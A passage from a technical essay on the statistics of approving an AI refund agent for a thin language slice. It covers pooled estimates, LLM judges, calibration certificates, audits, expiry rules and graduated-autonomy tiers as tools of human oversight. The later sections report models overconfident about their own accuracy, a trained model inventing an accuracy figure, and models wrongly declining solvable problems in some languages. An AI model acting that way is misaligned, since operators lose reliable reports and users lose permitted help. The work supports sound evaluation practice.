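Here ψ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and σ² is the variance of the slices' true error rates around their predictions. The prediction can be a simple average or a regression on known features of the slices. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (Rao and Rao, 2026) explains that the expected squared error falls from ψ to γψ if the model is right and its parameters are known. The formula comes from a 1979 paper by Fay and Herriot on incomes in small places.

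For the refund slice, the direct estimate is 6.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points, so ψ is about 14. Suppose the other languages predict an error rate of 8%.

| Typical difference between slices (σ) | Weight on own data (γ) | Pooled estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.07 | 7.9% | 1.0 points |
| 2 points | 0.22 | 7.6% | 1.8 points |
| 4 points | 0.53 | 7.1% | 2.7 points |
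| 8 points | 0.82 | 6.7% | 3.4 points |
| No pooling | 1 | 6.4% | 3.7 points |

With σ = 2, the pooled estimate is as precise as a direct estimate from 4.5 times as many checks. But that precision comes from assuming that languages rarely differ by more than a few points, and nearly all the evidence for that assumption comes from the other languages.

The error γψ is also an average over many slices. For one slice whose true rate is d points from its prediction, the expected squared error is:

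γ²ψ + (1 − γ)²d²

With σ = 2, pooling beats the direct estimate only if d is below about 4.7 points. If the refund slice's true error rate were 16%, the pooled estimate would average 9.8%. A one-sided limit based on the pooled standard error would then fall below 13% about 60% of the time, so the operator would probably approve a bad slice even though the nominal risk of doing so is 5%. Pooling is most misleading for unusual slices, which separate checks are supposed to catch.

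The operator also has to estimate σ, and ten languages give little information about it. Some estimators can return zero, which would discard the slice's own data. Rao and Rao mention an adjusted likelihood method that always gives a positive value. The standard corrections for estimating σ and the prediction become accurate only as the number of slices grows.

### The dispute in survey statistics

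Survey statisticians have argued for decades about whether to publish direct estimates for small areas or estimates from models that also use data from other areas. According to *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011), direct methods have dominated official statistics since a landmark 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Their great advantage is that their validity depends on random sampling, which the statistician controls, and not on areas resembling one another.

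*Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (2024) illustrates the danger of relying on a model. It estimated deaths per 1,000 live births using two models that treated geography differently. One gave estimates between 22 and 26 for every local area, while the other gave estimates from 18 to 33. Even the second model's estimates, when combined into larger regions, were quite different from the direct estimates in several of them. Direct estimates become accurate with enough data, so large disagreements at the regional level count against the model.

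The case for models is that direct estimates are often useless where people need them most. A direct estimate is very unreliable for an area with three respondents and impossible for an area with none. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011) argues that statisticians who favored direct estimates had no success with small areas until they started borrowing strength themselves. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013), a review, concludes that model-based predictions are generally more accurate, but still uses direct estimates to check and adjust them.

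There are several compromises. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes *benchmarking*, which can multiply all the small-area estimates by one factor so that their total matches a reliable direct estimate. This corrects the total, but individual areas may still be wrong. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) explains that *model-assisted* methods use a model to improve precision while keeping the main guarantees of random sampling, even if the model is wrong. Rao and Rao describe fitting the model to minimise prediction error, which can do much better than the usual fit when the model is wrong.

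There is a strong case for using models in most official statistics, because a statistics office wants its whole set of estimates to be accurate and may reasonably accept larger errors in a few unusual areas. An operator's approval, however, applies to one slice, and if that slice is unusual, its customers are the ones harmed by the larger error. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding which slices to check next, but approval should depend on the slice's own labels. The direct method rightly gives no basis for approving a slice that has no labels.

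### Tests on machine-learning models

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) used partial pooling to evaluate medical prediction models. They fitted a second model to describe how the first model's scores varied with age, sex, race and other features, then used it to calculate each subgroup's performance.

They tested this on simulated heart-disease data for five million people and on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. Each time, they treated results from the full data as the truth and tried to recover them from a small sample. With 5,000 patients from the hospital data, the pooled estimates always had narrower intervals than the direct ones and were often more accurate. The gains were largest in the smallest groups.

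Pooling can also increase error when its assumption fails. In simulations with complex interactions between features, a pooling model that ignored those interactions had a much higher error than the direct estimates for one of the measures. Miller and colleagues could detect this by checking how well the pooling model fitted held-out data, and they recommend returning to direct estimates when the fit is poor. But a small group provides few held-out cases for that check. The study's intervals were also slightly too narrow. Miller and colleagues measured how well scores ranked and classified patients, and left calibration to future work.

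*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports similar gains from a later method, including reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. These studies support pooling to reduce average error across groups, but they don't show that a pooled interval is safe to use for approving a particular group.

### Cheap labels from a model

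An operator can also have a language model judge every refund and use staff checks to correct the judge's errors. This is called *prediction-powered inference*. With a label of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, the basic estimator is:

error rate = judge's error rate on all cases + mean of (human label − judge's label) on the human-checked cases

Suppose the judge flags eight of the 100 routine refunds. Among the 20 that staff checked, it flagged two and staff found one mistake. The corrected routine error rate is 8% + (1 − 2)/20, or 3%, which is an estimated three mistakes. Adding the four mistakes that staff found in the 40 disputed refunds gives an overall error rate of (4 + 3)/140, or 5.0%, compared with 6.4% from the staff checks alone. The judge's bias doesn't bias the result, because the staff checks were chosen at random and measure that bias.

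A weak judge could still make the estimate noisier. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's labels by a factor that it estimates from the data. If the judge is nearly useless, the factor is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the resulting effective sample size as:

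N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N))

N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the total number of cases and ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. The table shows what 60 randomly chosen human checks would be worth.

| ρ² | 140 cases in total | 1,000 cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 74 |
| 0.4 | 78 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 91 | 138 |

A thin slice benefits less because it also has few cases for the judge to label. Even with a perfect judge, N_eff could not exceed the 140 refunds on file, which is still too few for a good chance of approval. The method is better suited to a slice with thousands of logged cases but few labels.

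In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 cases, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 made the human labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many labels without a judge, but there was little reliable gain when ρ² was below 0.2. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from PPI++ on data where the judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's, even with 100 to 500 human labels. The gain for a slice depends on the correlation within that slice. A judge that recognises bad refund decisions in English may miss them in the less common language, and a correction estimated from English cases would not reveal that.

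Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The 20 routine checks fall between these figures. Staff must also not use these checks to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those cases than on the others. If staff choose new checks in response to earlier results, the standard formulas may no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although newer methods relax this assumption.

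Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem. If the judge matched all 20 routine checks, the correction would be zero and the method would treat the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false alarm and one invented miss to the labelled set, which keeps the estimated bias at zero but restores some uncertainty.

The correction is also needed when agreement is high. In one simulated setting, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), usually described as almost perfect. About 37% of tests on its uncorrected labels still reported a difference that didn't exist. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human labels a study needs. It accepts replacing people with a judge in some low-stakes settings but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessments.

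### Certificates without any labels

Some calibration checks need no labels, because they test whether answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose the operator separately asks the agent for the probability that each decision is right and the probability that it is wrong, and the answers average 0.92 and 0.20. These averages add up to 1.12, but the true shares of right and wrong decisions add up to 1. The two averages must therefore be off by at least 0.12 in total, or an average of at least 0.06 each.

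Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out the largest calibration error that such contradictions can prove. In a study planned in advance, he tested four systems on two sets of texts. Seven of the eight combinations passed a pilot test, and all seven then received positive certificates. The minimum average calibration errors they established ranged from 0.029 to 0.194, between about half and nine-tenths of the errors estimated from labels.

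The certificates can show that something is wrong, but they can't support an approval. An agent that always gives 0.92 for "right" and 0.08 for "wrong" is perfectly consistent, even if half its decisions are wrong. Kato therefore reads a certificate of zero as "not refuted" and says that certificates can't replace labeled audits.

Even a positive certificate doesn't identify the faulty answer. In the refund example, the 0.92 could be exactly right and the 0.20 far too high. The certificates also used between 2,000 and 10,000 texts. The 200-text pilot for the eighth combination gave zero. The 140 refunds could reveal a large contradiction, but they would probably miss a moderate one.

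### Training for calibration on many groups

*Multicalibration* addresses the problem during training by requiring a predictor to be calibrated on many groups at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) uses the example of a hospital's risk score. Within every listed group, such as older patients or patients of one clinic, the share of patients at each score who have the predicted event must match that score. The list may be very long, and many of the groups may overlap.

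*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes that multicalibration with an error of at most ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ cases if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Overall calibration to the same error takes on the order of ε⁻² cases, because a constant prediction close to the average outcome is enough. For ε = 0.05, these orders are 8,000 and 400, before constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of groups, multicalibration also takes on the order of ε⁻² cases, because the learner can divide the population into a fixed number of cells and estimate an average for each.

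These guarantees only weakly limit the error in a thin slice because they weight each group's error by its share of the population. If a group's share is p, an overall guarantee of ε limits the error within that group only to ε/p. Suppose the 140 refunds are part of a file of 10,000, so p is 0.014. A guarantee of 0.05 then allows an error of up to 3.6 within the slice, which is no limit because the error in a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the slice's own error to 0.05 would require ε = 0.0007.

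The guarantee also requires enough data and an algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions, so a developer's statement that it trained for multicalibration doesn't show that the guarantee holds. Okoroafor treats checking someone else's predictor as a separate problem and shows that, for some very large collections of groups, it can take more computation than training a new one. Checking a single named slice is much simpler. Staff label cases that the developer didn't use for training, and the operator calculates the usual interval.

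### Overall validity in a survey of attitudes to AI

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows how a guarantee can hold overall but not for some groups. The study used 4,591 responses to a Pew survey to predict, on a five-point scale, how people expected AI to affect them. For each person, the system gave a set of possible answers meant to contain the real one 90% of the time. The study measured coverage rather than calibration, but the question about subgroups is the same.

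Over 100 random divisions of the data, the sets from the paper's best model contained the real answer 90.5% of the time. Among 12 groups defined by race and education, average coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. The paper emphasises a larger gap of 13.5 points, the average difference between the best and worst groups in each division. Much of that gap could be chance, because coverage for a group with 45 people in the test data has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 12 such groups.

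Rafe and Das then set a separate threshold for each group. The average gap within a division grew to 14.7 points, because thresholds based on as few as 32 people varied a lot. But the range of the groups' average coverage shrank from 5.6 to 3.8 points. Separate thresholds therefore corrected some persistent differences between groups but added noise to each result. That noise matters because an operator normally has only one calibration sample.

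They also tried partial pooling, giving each group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of calibration cases. The gap within a division was 13.3 points, almost the same as with one shared threshold, and the range of average coverage was 3.4 points. Pooling removed most of the added noise, but it gave no formal guarantee for any group.

### Labelling more cases

Collecting new labels from the slice itself works even if the slice doesn't resemble any other. If staff check 600 of the company's 10,000 refunds at random, only about eight will be in the less common language. They could instead check all 140 refunds in that language and 460 of the other 9,860. Each check in the less common language would have a weight of 1, and each of the others a weight of 21.4. The effective sample size for the whole company would fall from 600 to about 473, but the slice would have 140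 equally weighted checks instead of about eight.

The best division of a labelling budget depends on what the operator wants to learn. The table assumes that every language has an 8% error rate and gets its own one-sided test at 95% confidence, with no correction for multiple tests.

| Language | Past refunds | Checks in proportion to size | Chance of approval | Nearly equal checks | Chance of approval |
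|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 480 | Over 95% | 150 | 58% |
| Spanish | 1,500 | 90 | 41% | 150 | 58% |
| Polish | 360 | 22 | 16% | 150 | 58% |
| Less common language | 140 | 8 | 0% | 140 | 55% |

Proportional checks estimate the company's total error rate well, but they average about 1.5 approvals, compared with 2.3 for nearly equal checks. The operator may still prefer to secure approval for English if it matters most because it has 80% of the cases. The operator should settle these priorities before labelling, along with the allowance for testing several slices.

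The division of checks within a slice matters too. For a weighted average, the most efficient plan is *Neyman allocation*, which makes the number of checks in each group proportional to:

number of cases × standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation is about 0.30 for disputed refunds and 0.22 for routine ones, so the best split of 60 checks would have been about 21 disputed and 39 routine. That would have given an effective sample size of about 62, compared with 43 for the 40 disputed and 20 routine refunds that staff checked. Staff spent two-thirds of their checks on the smaller group because they checked every dispute, which probably seemed prudent.

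The next checks should therefore all be routine. If staff check 20 more at random and the routine error rate stays at 5%, the effective sample size will rise from 43 to about 76, so each new check adds more than one effective observation. Checking all 80 would still leave the total short of the 183 to 245 checks needed for an 80% chance of approval, so the company would have to wait for 43 to 105 more refunds. If the first 140 took a year to arrive, the wait would be about four to nine months, and somewhat longer once the operator accounts for having already looked at the first results.

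## What happens after a slice is refused or approved

The company needs months to collect enough checks for the refund slice. If the slice is refused, staff decide customers' refund requests during that time. Staff are slower than the agent, cost more and also make mistakes, so refusal isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

### What refusal costs

The earlier break-even rule divided the cost of a review by the cost of a wrong decision, which assumes that reviewers are always right. A fuller comparison also needs the reviewers' error rate, h, and the cost of delay, D. With e for the agent's error rate, R for the cost of a review and C for the cost of a wrong decision, the expected costs per case are:

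acting alone = e × C

refusal = R + D + h × C

Acting alone is therefore cheaper if:

e < h + (R + D) / C

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, as before, and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time and delay costs nothing, refusal costs $6.50 per case. The break-even error rate is therefore 13%, which happens to match the operator's declared limit. Acting alone costs $3.20 per case at the slice's estimated error rate of 6.4%, and $9.15 at 18.3%, the upper end of the Korn–Graubard interval.

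On the best estimate, refusing the slice costs an extra $3.30 per case, or about $460 for 140 cases. The company avoids a larger loss if the agent is much worse than it looks, and it gets 140 labels that may settle whether to approve the slice in later years. That seems a fair price, but only if someone records the labels, because without them the company will keep paying it indefinitely.

If staff can easily reverse a wrong refund decision, the agent could also act immediately and staff could check every case afterwards. This takes the same labour and produces the same labels as checking beforehand, without making customers wait. It is unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo.

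Refusing a slice may also change the reviewers' error rate. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients in cases based on real hospital patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. Clinicians first worked without AI, then saw AI predictions for either all three conditions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments when working alone and 42% when they saw the deferral message.

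Hiding the wrong predictions still led to more accurate treatment than showing them. Treatment accuracy was 62% without AI, 50% when clinicians saw wrong predictions and 55% when those predictions were hidden. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Refusing a whole slice avoids this problem because reviewers don't see a partial set of predictions.

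The operator should still measure h during the refusal, because the error rate from before the company had an agent may no longer apply. If h rose from 3% to 8%, the break-even rate would be 18%, and refusal would cost more than approval at almost every error rate in the interval.

### A refusal that does more harm

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial of eye exams for people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, which can damage the retina. All 81 people in one group completed an exam by an autonomous AI system during a clinic visit. The other 83 received a referral to an eye-care provider, and 22% of them completed an exam within six months.

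If disease is equally common among those who do and don't attend, referral can find at most 22% of it, even if providers never miss a case. The AI exam would do worse only if it missed more than 78% of cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a trial with 900 patients in which an autonomous system detected 87% of cases. The trial studied a different population, but 87% is far above 22%. Patients must also see a provider after the exam, and 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result did so. Together, these figures suggest that about 56% of those with disease would reach a provider after an AI exam, compared with at most 22% through referral.

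The trial compared an immediate exam with a referral elsewhere, so a camera in the clinic with a human reader might provide much of the same benefit. Delay seems to matter too. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a trial in Rwanda screened 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 who needed a referral. Of those who got an immediate AI result, 51.5% took up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

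In this setting, refusing every case in a thin slice, such as younger children, would leave many patients with no exam. A better default might be to let the system refer patients immediately and have a person reread the images it labels normal. Before refusing a slice, an operator should find out how many of its cases a person will actually handle, and how soon.

### Who waits

Thin slices often consist of people from minority groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) divided a standard set of census records into groups of people with identical values on every variable. They found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A rule that refuses thin slices would therefore send non-white people to manual review far more often, even if it never used race.

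In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this objection under UK law for systems that withhold uncertain predictions about loans and reoffending. They argue that loan applicants from under-represented groups would wait longer and depend more on individual loan officers' judgment. This could be indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The organisation would have to show that less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the scores or showing the prediction with a warning, were not good enough. Sargeant and colleagues consider direct discrimination unlikely, because uncertainty is not a close enough proxy for race or sex. A slice that the operator defines by race or sex would probably be harder to defend.

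Sargeant and colleagues also doubt that human review corrects the unfairness. They cite evidence that most loan officers' decisions to override a model are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. Their preferred alternative, a warning, has the same weakness, since a prejudiced officer can cite it to reject a favourable prediction.

The people the fairness objection is concerned about would also bear the errors if the agent acted on unproven scores. If its true error rate on the refund slice were 25%, about 35 of the 140 customers would get a wrong decision, compared with 11 at the 8% its scores imply. A score threshold wouldn't reliably protect them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested a model that classified whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases with the highest scores, its accuracy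 rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found a similar problem in income predictions. When a classifier abstained based on uncertainty, the false negative rate differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. A method that also withheld predictions likely to be unfair reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points.

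Refusal rates need not differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, set to abstain on about 20% of cases. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender category. The rate was 15% to 18% for younger students and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

Holding every group to the same statistical standard can also widen the differences in outcomes between groups. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran preregistered randomised experiments in which people did difficult classification tasks with a list of likely answers from a model. The lists improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Adjusting them to contain the right answer equally often for every group made the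 differences larger. The harder groups needed longer lists to meet that standard, and longer lists are less helpful.

Requiring the same ε and δ for every slice has a similar effect, because the thinnest slices wait longest for approval. Relaxing the standard for them would shorten the wait but expose the same customers to more mistakes. It seems fairer to keep the standard and devote more resources to the slice, such as by checking its cases first and limiting how long its customers wait. The operator should also report waiting times and reviewers' error rates by slice.

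### Labels from refused cases

Staff can collect the evidence needed to end a refusal while it is in force. The agent still decides each refund and gives a score, but its decision has no effect. Staff decide the case without seeing the agent's answer, which might influence them, and someone then compares the two decisions. Every case gets a label with a weight of 1, so the slice gains 140 effective observations a year. When staff and the agent disagree, a second person should determine which decision was right, since staff are sometimes wrong too.

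If the agent can make several attempts or the threshold has not been set, staff need to label the answers that each possible rule would release. Cho and Sun do this by assigning each pilot task a random threshold and running the system until an answer scores above it. An expert then grades that answer. They also record the tasks that produced no such answer, because these count towards the automation rate.

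Approval usually ends this supply of labels. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes this point about autonomous eye exams, which reach more patients by removing the clinician but lose the clinician's feedback. After approval, the refund operator would hear mainly from customers who dispute a decision. In the 140 past cases, disputes revealed four mistakes, which is 10% of disputed cases and 2.9% of all cases. Neither figure is close to the weighted error rate of 6.4%. Customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received, so more disputes would not correct the bias.

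To correct for this, staff can audit a random sample of the undisputed cases and weight each audited case by one divided by its chance of being audited. The table shows how much evidence different audit rates provide each year if staff also check all 40 disputes.

| Share of routine cases audited | Checks | Weight of each routine check | Kish's n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 20% | 60 | 5 | 36 |
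| 50% | 90 | 2 | 82 |
| 100% | 140 | 1 | 140 |

A 10% audit may be plenty for English refunds, but it's close to useless here.

Some outcomes remain unknown even after an audit of the file. As O'Neill and Costello mention, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Human review doesn't solve this, because loan officers also see no repayments from the people they turn down. The lender could grant a random 2% of the loans that its system would refuse, and give each of them a weight of 50. It can expect to lose money on these loans, so it may want to limit the audit to small ones. As with the refund checks, the weight is valid only if the lender picks applicants at random, and it can't represent anyone who had no chance of an audit loan.

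### What an approval covers

An approval applies to the system version, population and threshold that the operator tested. The guarantee from Cho and Sun, for example, assumes that both AI components and the rules for running them stay fixed. A new refund policy or prompt can break that assumption even if the agent's scores look the same.

Balaji, who studied certificates for small models' answers to school mathematics problems, also applied the scoring method and threshold from those problems to questions about science, common sense, strategy and logic. The permitted error rate was each model's overall error rate on the mathematics problems. He tested 72 combinations of model, new task and type of score.

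| New task, compared with the permitted error rate | Combinations | Error among accepted answers above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | 45 | 40 |
| Easier | 27 | 0 |

The largest excess was 28 percentage points. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the error rate among all answers, so the threshold barely filtered out mistakes. The 72 combinations share only a few models, so they are not independent evidence, and larger models may transfer better. Even so, a certificate from an easy task gave almost no protection on a harder one.

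Balaji also kept the task the same and changed how the system produced answers. Two models generated up to 32 answers to each problem and submitted the one with the highest score. This favours answers whose scores are too high, so the old threshold may no longer correspond to the same error rate. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the permitted rate, for both models and the two main scores (the internal-state probe and the word probabilities).

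| Model and score | One answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The error rate rose above the limit in three of the four pairs. But at most 5.6% of all test runs exceeded the limit, because most runs accepted nothing. An operator who monitored only that percentage would have missed the problem.

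Calibrating on the selected answers restores the guarantee, but the average automation rate was then 0.5% or less in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, the rate rose from 9% to 22% because selection had made that model's answers more accurate. The refund agent therefore needs a new approval if it starts drafting several decisions and submitting the one it scores highest.

A new version of the agent doesn't always require new labels. Staff already know the right decision for every refund they have checked, so the company can run the new version on those cases and compare its decisions with theirs. This works only if nobody used the same cases to improve the agent and if they still resemble current ones.

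### Expiry and withdrawal

Even without a known change, old evidence becomes less relevant. The simplest way to handle this is an expiry date, with each check given full weight until then and none afterward. The refund slice needs 183 to 245 checks for an 80% chance of one-sided approval. It has 140 cases a year, all of them checked, so the operator would have to accept evidence as old as 16 to 21 months.

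Recency weights are the gradual alternative, but they cap n_eff. If each month adds m effective checks and the weights halve every H months, the cap is:

m × (1 + r) / (1 − r), where r = 2^(−1/H)

| Weights halve every | Highest n_eff, all cases checked | Highest n_eff, 20% audit of routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 101 | 26 |
| 6 months | 202 | 52 |
| 12 months | 404 | 105 |

With the audit, the slice can't reach 183 in any of these rows. If the company stops checking most routine cases after approval, it will eventually lack the evidence to renew that approval. For a slice this small, staff may have to keep checking every case after the agent has acted. Automation would then save customers time but save the company little labour.

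The operator also needs a rule for withdrawing approval before it expires. Waiting for proof of failure takes too long. Suppose the operator adapts the running score for repeated checks, multiplying it by 0.20/0.13 for each mistake and by 0.80/0.87 for each correct decision, and withdraws approval when the score reaches 20. An acceptable agent has at most a 5% chance of ever losing approval this way. But if the error rate rises to 20%, withdrawal takes roughly 160 checks, or more than a year's worth of these refunds.

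Suspending approval should therefore require weaker evidence than granting it. Good reasons to suspend it include a change to the agent or the refund rules, missed audits, or an upper limit on the error rate that has risen above 13%. A shift in the average score or in the mix of refunds also justifies a closer look, and can be detected without labels. A false alarm leads to a period of extra reviews.

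### When the model decides for itself

A language model can also decide when to hand a case to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this with eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each prompt included a simple prediction rule and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

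Each model had an implicit threshold, an estimate of how accurate the rule would have to be for the model to escalate only half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, 56% for a small Qwen3.5 model and 81% for a much larger Qwen3.5 model. For two models it was above 100%, meaning they would usually escalate even if the rule were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

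The models also misjudged their own accuracy, judging by how often they escalated when the accuracy was not stated. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Such errors shift the point at which a model acts. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should act when its chance of being right is at least 75%. A model that overestimates that chance by ten points will act when the true chance is only 65%.

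When the small Qwen model received the cost ratio and had time to reason, its share of correct choices to act or escalate rose from 62% to 79%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made almost no errors, even on a type of task that wasn't in the training data. But when the trained model wasn't given the accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but only 48% to 68% of its choices were right when the cost ratio was four.

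For a thin slice, nobody knows that missing figure. The model's own estimate is another score that needs calibration, and asking the model to be careful doesn't supply the labels needed to calibrate it. Self-escalation can also vary by language for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), several multilingual models received mathematics problems and a prompt designed to make them watch for unsolvable ones. They wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Self-escalation may still help identify difficult cases within an approved slice, but the slice's approval has to depend on a rule outside the model.

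### What 50 actions can show

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes one such outside rule, from Amazon's cloud-computing business. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score determines what the agent may do:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
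|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, its score must stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum for the whole window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum. Software outside the agent enforces the permissions, and any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new test. The system also inserts artificial cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic, and it can restore the last stable version. Several of these precautions would suit the refund agent.

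The composite score is weak evidence for autonomy because it doesn't enforce a limit on the error rate. An agent with perfect marks on the other four measures needs only 84% accuracy to reach the 96 points required for full access, and about 64% to keep it. An agent that failed so often would probably lose points elsewhere too, and AWS offers the weights only as a starting point.

The sample is also small. If 50 independent actions include no mistakes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, and with one mistake it is 9.1%. Requiring a perfect score in 50 successive windows would lower the limit only to 3%, because the overlapping windows would cover just 99 different actions. Actions within one task are often related, which weakens the evidence further. With ten actions per task and a correlation of 0.25 between them, 50 actions provide about as much evidence as 15 independent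 ones, and a perfect record gives an upper limit of about 18%.

Under the refund operator's 13% limit, 50 checks would support approval only if they found at most two mistakes. An agent with an 8% error rate has a 23% chance of meeting that standard. A window of 50 checks is more useful as an alarm. If the operator withdraws approval at eight mistakes, an agent with a 20% error rate triggers the alarm 81% of the time, and one with an 8% error rate does so 4% of the time. Recalculating after every action would raise both probabilities over time.

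The window also combines all kinds of actions. If 140 of the company's 10,000 refunds are in the less common language, the last 50 actions will include fewer than one of them on average. The agent could get every refund in that language wrong and keep its full access. A separate window for the slice would avoid this but would take more than four months to fill.
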